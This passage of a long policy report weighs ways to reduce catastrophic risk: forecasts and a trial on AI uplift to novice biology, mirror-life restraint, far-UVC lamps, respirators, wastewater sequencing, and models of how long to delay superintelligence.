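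The Forecasting Research Institute then asked what would happen if governments made DNA screening compulsory and AI developers kept their models' weights private and protected the models against users who try to trick them. The median estimate fell to 0.4%, according to the institute's memo on the study. The last column below extends each yearly estimate over ten years.

| Conditions | Yearly risk | Risk over ten years |
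|---|---|---|
| Without the new AI abilities | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| With the new abilities | 1.5% | 14.0% |
| With the new abilities, model safeguards and compulsory screening | 0.4% | 3.9% |

On these figures, safeguards would remove 90% of the danger that AI adds, without anyone giving up AI. That would be a strong argument for this option if the conditions were realistic, but compulsory screening is still only a proposal in most places, and several companies let anyone download the weights of capable models.

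The estimates also have the usual weakness of forecasts about rare events. And they are conditional, so some of the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% may reflect other differences the specialists expected in a world with such capable AI. Most of the specialists also underestimated AI progress. They expected no model to match the virologists before 2030, but tests showed that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

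A model that scores well on tests may not help a beginner in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* by randomly assigning 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best language models of mid-2025. Over eight weeks, the participants used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus.

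Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the other group (6.6%) finished the core sequence of tasks. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 69% succeeded against 55% without AI, but chance could explain the differences. The researchers' pooled estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

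The Forecasting Research Institute had asked people to predict the trial's outcome, and *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* reports that superforecasters came closer than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most participants slightly lowered their estimates of the likelihood of a large human-caused outbreak. They said they would expect such an outbreak to be twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold improvement. A 1.4-fold improvement would justify a much smaller rise, which makes the earlier jump from 0.3% to 1.5% look too large for the models of 2025.

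The trial is better evidence than the forecasts of how much those models helped beginners, because it measured what people could do. It can't support much beyond that. It recorded nine successes in total, so it could have missed a substantial effect, and AI models have improved a great deal since. A trained biologist might also gain more from the same advice than a novice.

An epidemic that kills 100,000 people kills about one person in 80,000, so none of this settles the risk of extinction. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament differed a hundredfold on that risk. Screening is still close to what Graham and Wiener call a risk-superior option. It makes attacks harder, whether or not they involve AI, and doesn't stop legitimate research. But it does nothing against natural pandemics or people who modify an existing organism instead of ordering its DNA. Gronvall therefore calls it only one of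 many tools and also wants more money for vaccines and hospitals.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all these molecules reversed. Nobody has made one, though *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* describes early steps towards it, including mirror versions of small proteins and of the enzymes that process them.

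In *Regenesis*, the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis suggested that mirror organisms could not interact with the rest of life and would therefore be safe to use in industry. Ordinary viruses could not infect them, so they might make drugs and chemicals without contamination. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* (2026) recounts how this isolation came to look like the main danger, since an organism that nothing can infect or digest may be impossible to stop.

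Immune systems recognise bacteria by fitting receptors to the shapes of their molecules, as a glove fits only one hand. *Microbial Primer* explains that nearly all the bacterial molecules that set off the body's first line of defence have a handedness, so their mirror versions probably would not trigger it. Immune cells also use such receptors to find and swallow bacteria. Outside the body, mirror bacteria would escape most predators and viruses that keep ordinary bacteria in check, and could spread through soil and water.

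In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists described these dangers in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in Science. They concluded that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in many plant and animal species, including humans. They asked that nobody create such organisms without compelling evidence that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and that funders refuse to support attempts. They did not ask for an end to work on mirror-image molecules. Chemists can make those without a living mirror cell, and some may be good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly.

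Some biologists think the immune system would do better than this suggests. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* points out that the anthrax bacterium has a coat of right-handed amino acids, and that an experimental vaccine based on it produced antibodies that helped immune cells swallow the bacteria. But the same paper does not present this as reassuring, because the body would probably lack the help of T cells, which respond to proteins only after they have been cut into pieces. Mirror bacteria might also struggle to find food, since many natural nutrients have the wrong handedness, though some have no handedness.

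Nobody can settle these questions by releasing a mirror bacterium. The proposal still allows research on individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and can teach researchers a good deal. It puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to create a mirror bacterium, much as the Statement on Superintelligence would put it on AI developers.

### How the field stepped back

Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell but gave up that goal. Several of her co-authors set up the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund to continue the discussion, and it has held a series of international meetings. *Mirror life at the crossroads* describes a symposium in Tokyo where Japanese researchers who build synthetic cells debated regulation. In a video message to that meeting, the fund's deputy director, James Smith, said that mirror life might be possible within 10 to 30 years.

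A US government policy of July 2026 prohibits federal funding for research that could make biological agents much more dangerous. A footnote includes the creation of mirror organisms, according to Wain-Hobson's *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026). Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) lists penalties that include up to five years of ineligibility for funding. Like the DNA screening policy, this one works mainly through grants, so it would not stop a privately funded team or a laboratory abroad. This gap matters less for now than it does with DNA orders, because building a mirror cell would take skilled teams many years.

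The field could give up mirror life easily partly because it lost little. Nobody was selling mirror bacteria or had built a company around them, and most of the expected medical benefit comes from molecules that chemists can make without making the bacteria. Scientists also objected before anyone was close to success, so they didn't have to argue about who would lose a lead. None of these conditions holds for general AI, which already earns its developers a great deal of money and whose leading companies are only months apart.

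The objection that abstaining never brings risk to zero also doesn't apply to mirror life. Abstaining from it leaves nuclear war and natural pandemics as likely as before, but nobody claimed that mirror bacteria would prevent them. Mirror life is therefore a precedent for scientists agreeing not to build one thing, but it doesn't help us decide how much protection people should be willing to give up by abstaining.

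The mirror life case offers some guidance on where to draw a line. Adamala and colleagues drew theirs at an organism that can reproduce, which is much easier to define than a dangerous level of general intelligence. But the line will get harder to maintain. A cell-free system that makes mirror proteins could be a cheap way to produce medicines, and it would also bring a mirror cell closer. If researchers complete enough of these useful steps, a small team may be able to finish the last step in a year, rather than a large team in a decade. A footnote in one country's funding rules would then be weak protection.

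## Clean air, masks and early detection against pandemics

DNA screening makes an engineered pathogen harder to obtain, but it can't stop natural outbreaks, and a determined attacker may get past it. The remaining protection is to stop people from catching whatever is spreading. *Delay, Detect, Defend* (Esvelt, 2022) proposes a three-stage plan. Governments would first delay access to dangerous knowledge and materials through DNA screening and a treaty against experiments that identify viruses able to cause pandemics. They would then detect new pathogens early by sequencing the genetic material in sewage, and finally defend people with equipment that blocks infection by any pathogen.

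### Why general defences matter more for extinction

A vaccine works against one pathogen or a group of related ones. Researchers can design one within a day of reading a new virus's genome, but they still have to test, make and deliver it. The G7 countries aim to have a vaccine within 100 days. Esvelt points out that 100 days after scientists sequenced the omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus, it had infected a quarter of the United States and perhaps half of Europe. An attacker could also alter a pathogen to evade known vaccines, and researchers have so far failed to make vaccines against some natural viruses, such as HIV.

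Filters and ultraviolet light can work before anyone has identified the pathogen. Filters catch particles regardless of the genes they carry, and ultraviolet light damages the genetic material that all viruses and bacteria need. This matters most for preventing extinction, because a disease that could kill everyone would probably spread quickly and be untreatable.

These defences also don't have to reach everyone to prevent extinction. Esvelt would first equip the workers who provide food, water, power, policing and health care, about a tenth of the American population. If a pathogen killed everyone else in the country and the equipment failed for half of these workers, about 17 million people would survive. Humanity could recover from such a catastrophe.

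### Ultraviolet light in occupied rooms

Doctors began using ultraviolet lamps to disinfect hospital air almost a century ago. The usual mercury lamps emit light at 254 nanometres, which damages DNA and RNA but can also burn skin and eyes. Installers therefore aim it across the room above people's heads and rely on air currents to carry microbes through it.

Far-ultraviolet light has a short wavelength, usually 222 nanometres. Proteins absorb it so strongly that very little gets through the dead outer layer of the skin or the film of tears on the eye, but microbes are so small that the light still reaches their genetic material. A ceiling lamp can therefore disinfect the air in a room while people are in it.

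*Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber* (Eadie, Hiwar and colleagues, 2022) tested this in a sealed chamber of 32 cubic metres, about the size of a small office. Ventilation replaced the air three times an hour while a machine continuously released live *Staphylococcus aureus* bacteria. Once the level of bacteria was steady, the researchers sampled the air for 50 minutes with the lamps off and 50 minutes with them on. The table shows how far the number of live airborne bacteria fell.

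| Strength of light | One lamp | Five lamps |
|---|---|---|
| High | 93.7% | 98.4% |
| Medium | 65.9% | 92.0% |
| Low | 12.8% (could be chance) | 28.7% |

When bacteria are released at a constant rate, the level of live bacteria is inversely proportional to how fast they are removed or killed. A fall of 98.4% leaves 1.6%, so the removal rate must have risen from 3 air changes an hour to 3 / 0.016, or about 187. At high strength, the five lamps were therefore equivalent to about 184 extra air changes an hour. At medium strength they were equivalent to about 35, while a portable air filter would have added 6 to 15 in the same chamber.

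The light would probably work better against viruses than it did against the bacteria, because it kills airborne influenza and human coronaviruses more easily. But the chamber's air was well mixed, and lamps may do less in a larger room where air in the corners stays still. Buonanno, Kleiman and colleagues (2024) later tested four ceiling fixtures against a mouse virus in a room where people were working, and also found a large reduction (*222 nm far-UVC light markedly reduces the level of infectious airborne virus*).

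### Cleaner air and fewer infections

All these experiments counted live microbes, and the evidence on how many people fall ill is weaker. In 1942, researchers reported less measles and mumps in classrooms with upper-room lamps. Later studies did not find the same benefit, probably because children also infected one another in places without lamps, such as school buses. In a more recent hospital experiment, guinea pigs were exposed to air from tuberculosis patients. Without upper-room lamps, 35% caught the disease, compared with 9.5% with them.

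*Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, by Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, describes a randomised trial of upper-room UV lamps in the common areas of homes for older people. ASCP's *Germicidal UV Lights In Common Areas Of Long-Term Elder Care Facilities* (2025) reports 3.81 respiratory infections per zone in each six-week cycle with the lamps on and 4.17 with them off, a difference too small to show a benefit. A later analysis that pooled the whole study found 0.32 fewer infections a week with the lamps on, but the researchers had not planned it in advance. Residents also meet staff and visitors in their own rooms, which had no lamps.

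Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026), in *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, tested far-ultraviolet lamps in Danish care homes over six months. Only two of the 12 homes had lamps, one in its common rooms and the other in residents' rooms as well, while the other ten continued as usual, so the trial can't separate the effect of the lamps from ordinary differences between homes. One of the institutions involved also makes such lamps. Nix, Meeker and colleagues, in *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)*, describe a randomised trial in Canadian care homes that should provide better evidence.

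### Skin, eyes and ozone

The main international guideline limits exposure at 222 nanometres to 23 millijoules per square centimetre over eight hours. An American professional body allows about 480 for skin and 160 for eyes. At its brightest point, the highest setting in the chamber experiment exceeded every limit except the American one for skin, though Esvelt notes that eyes receive at most about 6% of the light from an overhead lamp.

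Studies of skin are mostly reassuring. Hairless mice that received 400 millijoules a day, five days a week, for 66 weeks showed none of the DNA damage that usually precedes skin cancer. The only long-term human study followed six eye doctors who were exposed to low doses for less than seven hours a week over one year. *Evaluation of ultraviolet irradiation at 254 nm and 222 nm* (2026) cites minor DNA damage in samples of living human skin at around 500 millijoules, close to the American daily limit.

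*Far-ultraviolet light causes direct DNA damage in human lung cells and tissues* (2025) reports a marker of broken DNA at only 5 to 50 millijoules. This is weak evidence against ceiling lamps, whose light doesn't reach the lungs. It matters more for proposals to treat infections inside the airways, and it is a reason to study the light's effects on open wounds, where the skin's dead layer is missing.

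Ozone may be the more practical problem. The lamps produce some, which reacts with vapours from cleaning products to form fine particles that people breathe in. A well-filtered lamp adds less than 10 parts per billion of ozone in ordinary use, according to research cited in *Evaluation of ultraviolet irradiation at 254 nm and 222 nm*, a study of disinfecting surfaces. Lerner, Mainelis and colleagues (2025), in *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics*, recommend combining the lamps with good ventilation or carbon filters. These risks would hardly matter during a deadly pandemic, but they matter if schools run the lamps for decades beforehand.

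Lerner and colleagues compare far-ultraviolet light with other ways of cleaning air. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different rooms and microbes.

| Method | Air changes an hour, or equivalent | Cost | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open windows | 14–15 in university classrooms | Low in mild weather | Heat, cold and noise |
| Better filters in existing ducts | About 1 extra in a simulated office | Low if the fans can cope | Small effect |
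| Home-made box of filters and a fan | About 15 in a 15-by-15-foot room | Under $100, then $80–90 a year | Noise |
| Upper-room ultraviolet | 24 in tuberculosis wards | $900–1,600 a fixture | Needs a high ceiling |
| Far-ultraviolet | 35–184 in the test chamber | $10,000–20,000 a year per 1,000 square feet | Price and gaps in safety evidence |
| Triethylene glycol vapour, which dries out microbes | 12–28 in test chambers | About $250, then $130 a year for a small room | Few studies in people |

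For now, they favour upper-room lamps and portable filters. That seems right, since both are much cheaper than far-ultraviolet lamps and researchers know more about their safety.

### Respirators for essential workers

A respirator seals against the face and filters the air its wearer breathes. Its protection factor is the concentration of particles outside the mask divided by the concentration inside. American workplace rules assign a factor of 10 to both a properly fitted disposable N95 and a reusable rubber or silicone half mask. *Innovating Respirators* gives factors of 25 to 1,000 for powered respirators, which use a fan to push filtered air into a mask or hood, and puts the price of a full set at about $1,500.

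Reusable half masks are much cheaper than N95s over time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* prices them at $20 to $40 each, compared with about $1 for an N95, but one reusable mask can last a worker for thousands of shifts. The facepiece often lasts ten years in storage and the filters five. A stockpile takes up about 1.5% of the warehouse space needed for the equivalent N95s. The federation also says that reusable masks protect workers better in practice, although the two types have the same rating.

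The number of masks needed depends on who counts as essential. Esvelt's narrower definition covers a tenth of the population, or about 34 million Americans, and masks for all of them would cost $0.7 billion to $1.4 billion. His wider definition, which includes financial services, covers 16.5%, and some counts are higher. For 85 million workers, two N95s a week for 15 weeks would cost about $2.6 billion. One reusable mask each would cost $1.7 billion to $3.4 billion, and the masks would still be usable afterwards.

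The Center for Health Security's *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators* (2024) proposed that the US government start by buying 200,000 respirators for about $10 million, enough for one in 170 of the essential workers Esvelt counts.

Half masks may not be enough against the worst pathogens. Esvelt estimates, very roughly, that someone sharing a small room with a measles patient might be exposed to 10,000 infectious units. A mask with a protection factor of 10 would still let in 1,000. ALLFED's *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (2025) cites an analysis finding that N95s would not keep indoor workers safe from a disease as transmissible as measles and as deadly as the 1918 influenza. The paper recommends reusable or powered respirators instead, but a reusable half mask with the same rating as an N95 would not obviously do much better.

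Combining defences helps because their effects multiply. If lamps removed 98% of the virus from the room, exposure would fall from 10,000 units to 200, and a powered respirator that cuts exposure 1,000-fold would reduce that to 0.2. But equipping 34 million people with these respirators at $1,500 each would cost about $51 billion. Esvelt wants engineers to develop a cheaper version that is comfortable, leaves the face visible and still works when someone wears it badly.

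### Spotting a pathogen nobody has seen

Most disease surveillance looks for known pathogens, so it could miss a new one until doctors notice unusual illnesses. A virus that spreads for years before causing symptoms, as HIV does, could infect much of humanity first. Untargeted sequencing avoids this problem:

1. Technicians collect sewage from a city or airport, or air filters from aircraft.
2. They extract all the genetic material and sequence it, without choosing what to look for.
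3. Software counts each short fragment and compares the counts over time.
4. Analysts investigate any fragment whose count rises exponentially, or that begins to appear at several sites.
5. Once they know the new sequence, laboratories make a targeted test, which is much more sensitive, and map where the pathogen has spread.

Sewage contains very little genetic material from human viruses. *Sequencing the wastewater virome* (2026) cites a study in which fewer than 0.6% of the sequenced fragments came from viruses of any kind, even after the researchers removed solids and bacteria. Most of those viruses infect bacteria or plants.

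American researchers have dealt with this by sequencing far more of each sample. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes a network called CASPER that had sampled 27 sites in nine states by December 2025, covering 13 million people. Its sequences tracked the rise and fall of COVID-19, influenza A and RSV, another common respiratory virus. So the method can follow viruses that are already widespread, but noticing a new one while it is rare is harder.

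The number of people who would catch a new virus before such a system detected it depends on how much virus they shed and how much of each sample the laboratory sequences. Suppose, for illustration, that when 1% of a city has caught the virus in the past week, one in ten million fragments in a sample comes from it. CASPER reads about a billion pairs of fragments per sample, so around 100 pairs would come from the virus. If analysts need that many to see a clear rise, they would detect the virus once 1% of the city had caught it in the past week. If people shed a tenth as much virus, analysts would detect it only at 10%. The actual ratio varies widely between viruses.

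If each case infects three others every five days, sequencing ten times as much would detect the virus at a tenth of the prevalence, but only about ten days earlier. More frequent sampling could matter as much. CASPER's 1,206 samples over two years average one per site every 16 days. Such an outbreak would grow about 36-fold in that time. Some sites joined late, so current sampling is probably more frequent than the average, but Esvelt wants daily sampling.

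A warning at 1% would leave little time, because without any response about a fifth of the city could catch the virus within the next two weeks. Respirators would therefore have to be in local stores already, and people would need to know when to use them. Esvelt also proposes a phone system that would tell people when a contact of a contact tests positive, so they could take precautions before the virus reached them.

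### How much transmission has to fall

Suppose again that each case infects three others. The outbreak shrinks only if each case infects fewer than one, so transmission has to fall by more than two-thirds. Assume, for illustration, that 60% of infections happen in shared buildings such as offices, schools and shops, and 40% at home. The number of people each case infects is then

*R* = 3 × [0.6 × (1 − *a*) × (1 − *m*) + 0.4 × (1 − *h*)],

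where *a* is the reduction from cleaner air in shared buildings, *m* the reduction from masks there, and *h* the reduction at home. A respirator with a protection factor of 10 blocks 90% of what its wearer would breathe in, so if two-thirds of people wear one, *m* is about 0.6.

| Measures | People infected by each case |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0 |
| Cleaner air halves transmission in shared buildings | 2.1 |
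| Two-thirds of people there also wear respirators | 1.6 |
| Cleaner air and isolation also halve transmission at home | 0.96 |
| Nine in ten people in shared buildings wear respirators | 0.77 |

Even perfect protection in shared buildings would leave each case infecting 1.2 people on average, because of infections at home. Reducing that number to just below 1 wouldn't be very useful either. At 0.96, with five days between a case and the ones it causes, new infections would take almost three months to halve, compared with about two weeks at 0.77.

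Cleaner air could replace the masks if it cut transmission in shared buildings by 80% and halved it at home. Cutting the virus in the air by 80% means removing it five times as fast, for example by going from 3 air changes an hour to 15. Cheap filters can do this, but they don't clean the air between two people talking face to face.

No combination in the table would contain measles, since each case can infect 12 to 18 people without immunity. Lerner and colleagues cite a model in which schools combined the best duct filters, much more ventilation and powerful portable air cleaners. Unvaccinated pupils in those schools still faced 30 times the risk of vaccinated pupils in ordinary classrooms. Esvelt expects that today's far-ultraviolet lamps alone would not contain a new disease as contagious as measles.

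### What it would cost, and who is paying

Untargeted sequencing and reusable masks for essential workers are cheap by the standards of national defence. Esvelt estimates that sequencing sewage at all 328 American ports of entry would cost under a billion dollars a year, and that a basic global network at major airports could cost as little as tens of millions.

Governments have mostly spent on medicine instead. A recent American pandemic plan requested more than two-thirds of its money for vaccines, drugs and other biomedical work. The United States has since cut back on vaccines too. In May 2025 the health department cancelled a contract with Moderna for an mRNA vaccine against bird flu, and in August it began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, saying it would favour other vaccine technologies. The Trump administration also proposed cutting the national wastewater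 programme, which mainly tests for known viruses, from about $125 million a year to $25 million.

The mRNA cuts make physical defences more important, because mRNA vaccines are among the fastest to design and make. The cuts also make those defences harder to sustain. Workers can wear respirators for months while they wait for a vaccine, but a longer wait means more mistakes.

### Slow adoption

Far-ultraviolet lamps would protect best if most buildings already had them when an outbreak began. Esvelt expects employers to pay for them because ordinary infections cost the American economy about $2,000 per worker each year. But at the prices he gives, the lamps would barely pay for themselves even if they prevented every illness. An office of 1,000 square feet might hold six people, whose illnesses would cost $12,000 a year, while the lamps would cost $10,000 to $20,000. He hopes that ultraviolet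 LEDs will become much cheaper, but their efficiency would have to improve at least 50-fold. Upper-room lamps are already cheap enough to be worth installing, yet they fell out of use after antibiotics and vaccines arrived.

Some people may also distrust the lamps. Lerner and colleagues warn that they might avoid buildings that have lamps or damage the equipment. Filters and open windows are more familiar, so they may protect more people even though they remove fewer microbes.

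### Several pathogens and other routes

An attacker might release several pathogens at once, and vaccine makers would then have to develop a separate vaccine for each. Air filters and germicidal light would work against all the airborne ones, but the protection would have to be strong enough for the most contagious.

Infection by routes other than the air is a more serious gap. Clean air and masks do nothing against HIV, which has killed about 36 million people, or against diseases that mosquitoes carry. They would help only partly against a virus that also spreads on hands and surfaces. In *Ceiling-mounted far-UVC fixtures reduce the surface bioburden in occupied clinical areas*, Mogensen, Jensen and colleagues (2025) found fewer microbes on surfaces under far-UVC lamps, but the light works less well on rough or dirty surfaces. Some of these researchers worked for a lamp maker. Sequencing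 can detect pathogens that spread by more of these routes, because it can find any pathogen whose genetic material reaches the sample.

Filters would catch mirror bacteria, and ultraviolet light would damage their DNA as it does ordinary DNA. But mirror bacteria could also live in soil and water and infect crops, which masks can't protect.

### Whether AI-assisted attackers would move faster

Esvelt predicted in 2022 that within a decade, tens of thousands of people would be able to cause a pandemic. AI could bring that date forward, although the trial with novices found no clear effect from mid-2025 models. Developers can release a more capable model every few months, but refitting the world's buildings takes decades.

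The slowest defence to deploy is therefore a poor one to rely on in the next few years. A government could buy tens of millions of reusable masks much sooner, and anyone can build a filter box from a fan in an afternoon. Expanding a sequencing network takes longer because it needs laboratories and trained staff, but it requires no new invention. Speeding up these protections is the simplest form of differential technological development, since none of them helps an attacker. AI might help someone find a more contagious pathogen, and people would then need more protection, but it could not make a virus able to pass through a filter that catches particles of its size.

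## How the options combine, and who could choose them

The ten options differ in which risk they lower, who can carry them out, and whether they depend on someone building frontier models. The table describes them as they stood in early December 2026.

| Option | Risk it lowers | Frontier AI needed? | Who must act | Adoption so far | Strongest evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
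| Delaying the launch of superintelligence | Transition | Yes | Leading developer for months, governments for years | None | Timing models | Nobody has measured how fast safety research lowers the risk |
| Waiting periods and training delays | Transition | Yes, later | One company for weeks, Congress for months | Anthropic's 14-day rule and six-week delay | Forecasts that a legal waiting period gains two to five months | Little time gained, hard for outsiders to check |
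| Conditional development | Transition | Yes, once safeguards work | Developers, auditors, a regulator | Company policies, no binding limit | OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after bad test results | Nobody knows how to prove a dangerous model safe |
| International slowdown | Transition, war over AI | Plan A yes, MIRI draft no | United States and China, then others | A dialogue and an incident channel | Estimate that officials could trace 98.5% of chips | A collapse could restart the race at higher speed |
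| Narrow AI | Transition, disease | No | Developers, funders, lawmakers | Wide use of narrow tools; Scientist AI still in research | AlphaFold's blind test, the Swedish breast-screening trial | Agents may outcompete tools |
| Cyber defenders first | Cyberattack, some transition risk | Yes | Developers, then software maintainers | Project Glasswing and similar schemes | Thousands of confirmed flaws | Maintainers have patched 12% of the reported open-source flaws |
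| Nuclear measures | Nuclear war | No | One state for some, all nuclear states for others | Most stalled; New START has lapsed | 83% fewer warheads than in 1986 | Small effect on extinction |
| Food after nuclear winter | Famine | No | Governments, food exporters | Research, no large-scale trial | Simulations of harvests and new foods | Assumes that factories and trade survive |
| DNA screening, no mirror life | Engineered pandemics | No | Suppliers, lawmakers, scientists | Binding for federally funded US laboratories | Updated software caught 97% of the likeliest redesigned toxins | Private buyers and foreign suppliers |
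| Clean air, masks, sewage sequencing | Pandemics, mainly airborne | No | Governments, employers | Patchy | 98% fewer live airborne bacteria in a test chamber | Slow to install, few trials on illness |

Five of the ten options need no frontier AI. Most of these also have better evidence, because researchers can count warheads, cancers and live bacteria. The case for the first four rows rests mostly on models and forecasts, because nobody can observe how much a waiting period lowers the chance of an event that has never happened.

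### How lower background risk buys time

Measures against nuclear war and pandemics make it safer to slow AI down. Under the rule for when to stop waiting, humanity should launch advanced AI once the transition risk has fallen to *m*/(*m* + *g*), where *m* is the yearly background risk of extinction and *g* is the rate at which safety research lowers the transition risk. If the transition risk starts at 10% and falls by 10% a year, and *m* is 0.1%, the best delay is about 23 years and the total risk is about 3.3%. If nuclear and biological measures halved *m* to 0.05%, the best delay would grow to about 30 years and the total risk would fall to about 2.0%.

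| Background risk a year | Launch now | Launch after 23 years | Launch after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 3.3% | 3.4% |
| 0.05% | 10% | 2.1% | 2.0% |

Most of the gain comes from making the waiting years safer, and the seven extra years add little. Lower background risk would not help someone who launched today, because in this model a successful launch ends that risk at once. Each kind of measure is therefore worth more when the other is in place.

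The halving is optimistic, though. A background risk of 0.1% a year is about three times Ord's figure for engineered pandemics, which is 0.033% a year when spread evenly over the century. (This comparison, like the delays above, is this report's arithmetic, not Ord's.) Adding his figure for nuclear war brings the total only to 0.034%, so even eliminating both dangers would leave two-thirds of the 0.1%. Halving both would lower *m* to about 0.083%, which lengthens the best delay to 25 years and lowers the total risk to 2.9%. Most of the rest of Ord's non-AI risk comes from unforeseen or poorly understood dangers, which these measures may not reduce.

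For someone who counts every death, as Bostrom does, a change of 0.05 points in extinction risk is tiny beside a yearly death rate of 2.5%. Medicine that slowed ageing would do far more to make waiting acceptable. Bostrom models an extreme case in which everyone's death rate falls to that of a healthy young adult as soon as general AI exists, before anyone deploys it widely. In that case the best pause is longer, but not hugely so, because most of the safety gains come early and he discounts the future at 3% a year. At a discount rate of 1.5%, very long waits become best if the risk is still high after the early safety research.

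### When AI raises the other risks first

So far *m* has been independent of AI, which is unrealistic. Bostrom writes that systems just short of general AI could spread the means to make biological weapons, enable vast drone swarms, destabilise politics or raise the stakes between countries enough to start a major war. Any medical benefits would arrive more slowly, so he thinks that if death rates change sharply around that time, they are more likely to rise than fall. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that governments might attack a rival to stop it from getting general AI first.

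Suppose such systems raise *m* fivefold, to 0.5% a year. Biosecurity specialists estimated a rise of that size in the risk of large human-caused epidemics, though their estimates looked too high for the models of 2025. Under the rule, the launch would then come after about seven years, and the lowest achievable total risk would be 8.2% instead of 3.3%. Advances in AI would thus have made the world more dangerous and made an earlier launch of superintelligence look sensible.

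Bostrom's advice to pause late assumes that safety research will speed up once researchers have the real system. In this model, the lowest total risk depends only on the starting risk and the ratio of background risk (*m*) to research speed (*g*). A late pause with five times the background risk is exactly as safe as an early one if research also goes five times as fast, and it takes under five years instead of 23. If research goes only twice as fast, the total risk is 5.8%. The safety windfall Bostrom expects would not last long enough for the fivefold case.

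He treats the extra danger as a reason to keep the pause short, but it is equally a reason to slow down before such systems exist, or to restrict who can use them during the pause. Most of the added danger comes from people having access to the systems, so a pause during which anyone could buy access would be much riskier than one with restricted access and DNA screening.

### The case for growing faster

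Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster technological progress can make long-term survival more likely, even if it is riskier at first. Suppose that each level of technology *A* carries a yearly chance of catastrophe δ(*A*), and that technology advances at speed *v*. The total risk builds up as

*X* = ∫ δ(*A*)/*v* d*A*,

and the chance of surviving is e^(−*X*). Moving twice as fast halves the time spent at each dangerous level. A century at 0.1% a year carries a total risk of 9.5%, but a society that crossed the same levels in 50 years would face 4.9%. If no safer level lies ahead, catastrophe comes eventually at any speed.

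They also explain why safer levels might lie ahead. As in Jones's model, people value survival more as they get richer, so they will give up more for safety. The yearly risk therefore rises, peaks and then falls. In an illustrative simulation, the risk is now 0.1% a year and starts to fall in about 25 years, and the chance of long-term survival is 65%. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. McAleese guessed that one year of safety research would remove one percentage point of transition risk. If he is right, even a ten-year leap is worth less than a one-year delay.

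The argument is weaker for dangers that come from developing a technology, such as the transition risk, than for dangers that come from having it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model yearly risk as proportional to *v*^ζ, where *v* is speed, so the risk of each step is proportional to *v*^(ζ−1). If ζ is 1, speed makes no difference to the total risk, because each experiment is equally dangerous however fast they are run. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total risk. People who think safety research needs time are in effect saying that ζ is above 1 for AI. Sensible regulation can widen the range in which speed helps, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that governments will choose it well.

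In one example, technology speeds up while policy improves on a fixed timetable, and the chance of long-term survival falls to zero. Arms treaties and building refits roughly follow such a timetable. *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reply to Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft, adds that fear of being conquered can drive a country to dangerous technology no matter how rich it is.

The revised version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), concludes that the safest rate of growth is typically above zero and may easily be high. 2PML's *Strategy* (2026) quotes a passage from it that allows for an upper limit, since some finite rate is safest if danger rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments.

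This is a strong argument against permanent stagnation but a much weaker one against slowing AI. Plan A, for example, combines a ten-year delay of superintelligence with very fast economic growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also say their argument does not count against regulating risky technologies, and that backing vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may do more than speeding up everything. Whether slowing frontier AI is similarly targeted depends on how much of future growth would come from frontier AI.

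### Who can take which option

Humanity may have options that no single company or state can choose alone. A company can hold back its own model, for instance, but a long delay of superintelligence requires at least the US and Chinese governments to take part.

Timing also affects who has a choice. Bostrom thinks the arrival date of general AI is hard to change much, because it depends on technical difficulty and on investment driven by competition. Company leaders or officials may have more choice over how long the pause afterwards lasts, and he thinks small changes to its length could matter more.

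Competition can prevent participants from choosing options they would all prefer. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed and raises the chance of disaster. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching general AI has a negative expected value.

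In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) starts from a similar puzzle about states. Under standard investment theory, it is better to wait when a project is very uncertain, yet the United States and China are speeding up while acknowledging that AI could fail catastrophically. Tan explains this as a game in which each country fears the other will move first. Both models help explain why a race might continue, but neither shows that it must, since an enforceable agreement would change the game.

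### Could or would

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether to judge a choice by what agents *could* do afterwards or by what they *would* do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) describes the standard example, devised by Holly Smith in 1978. A student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper before a job talk. If she agrees and writes the review, the student gets a first-rate job offer. If she declines, someone else gives mediocre comments and the student gets a second-rate offer. If she agrees but never writes the review, the student gets no offer. She is able to write it, but if she agreed, she would put it off and never do it.

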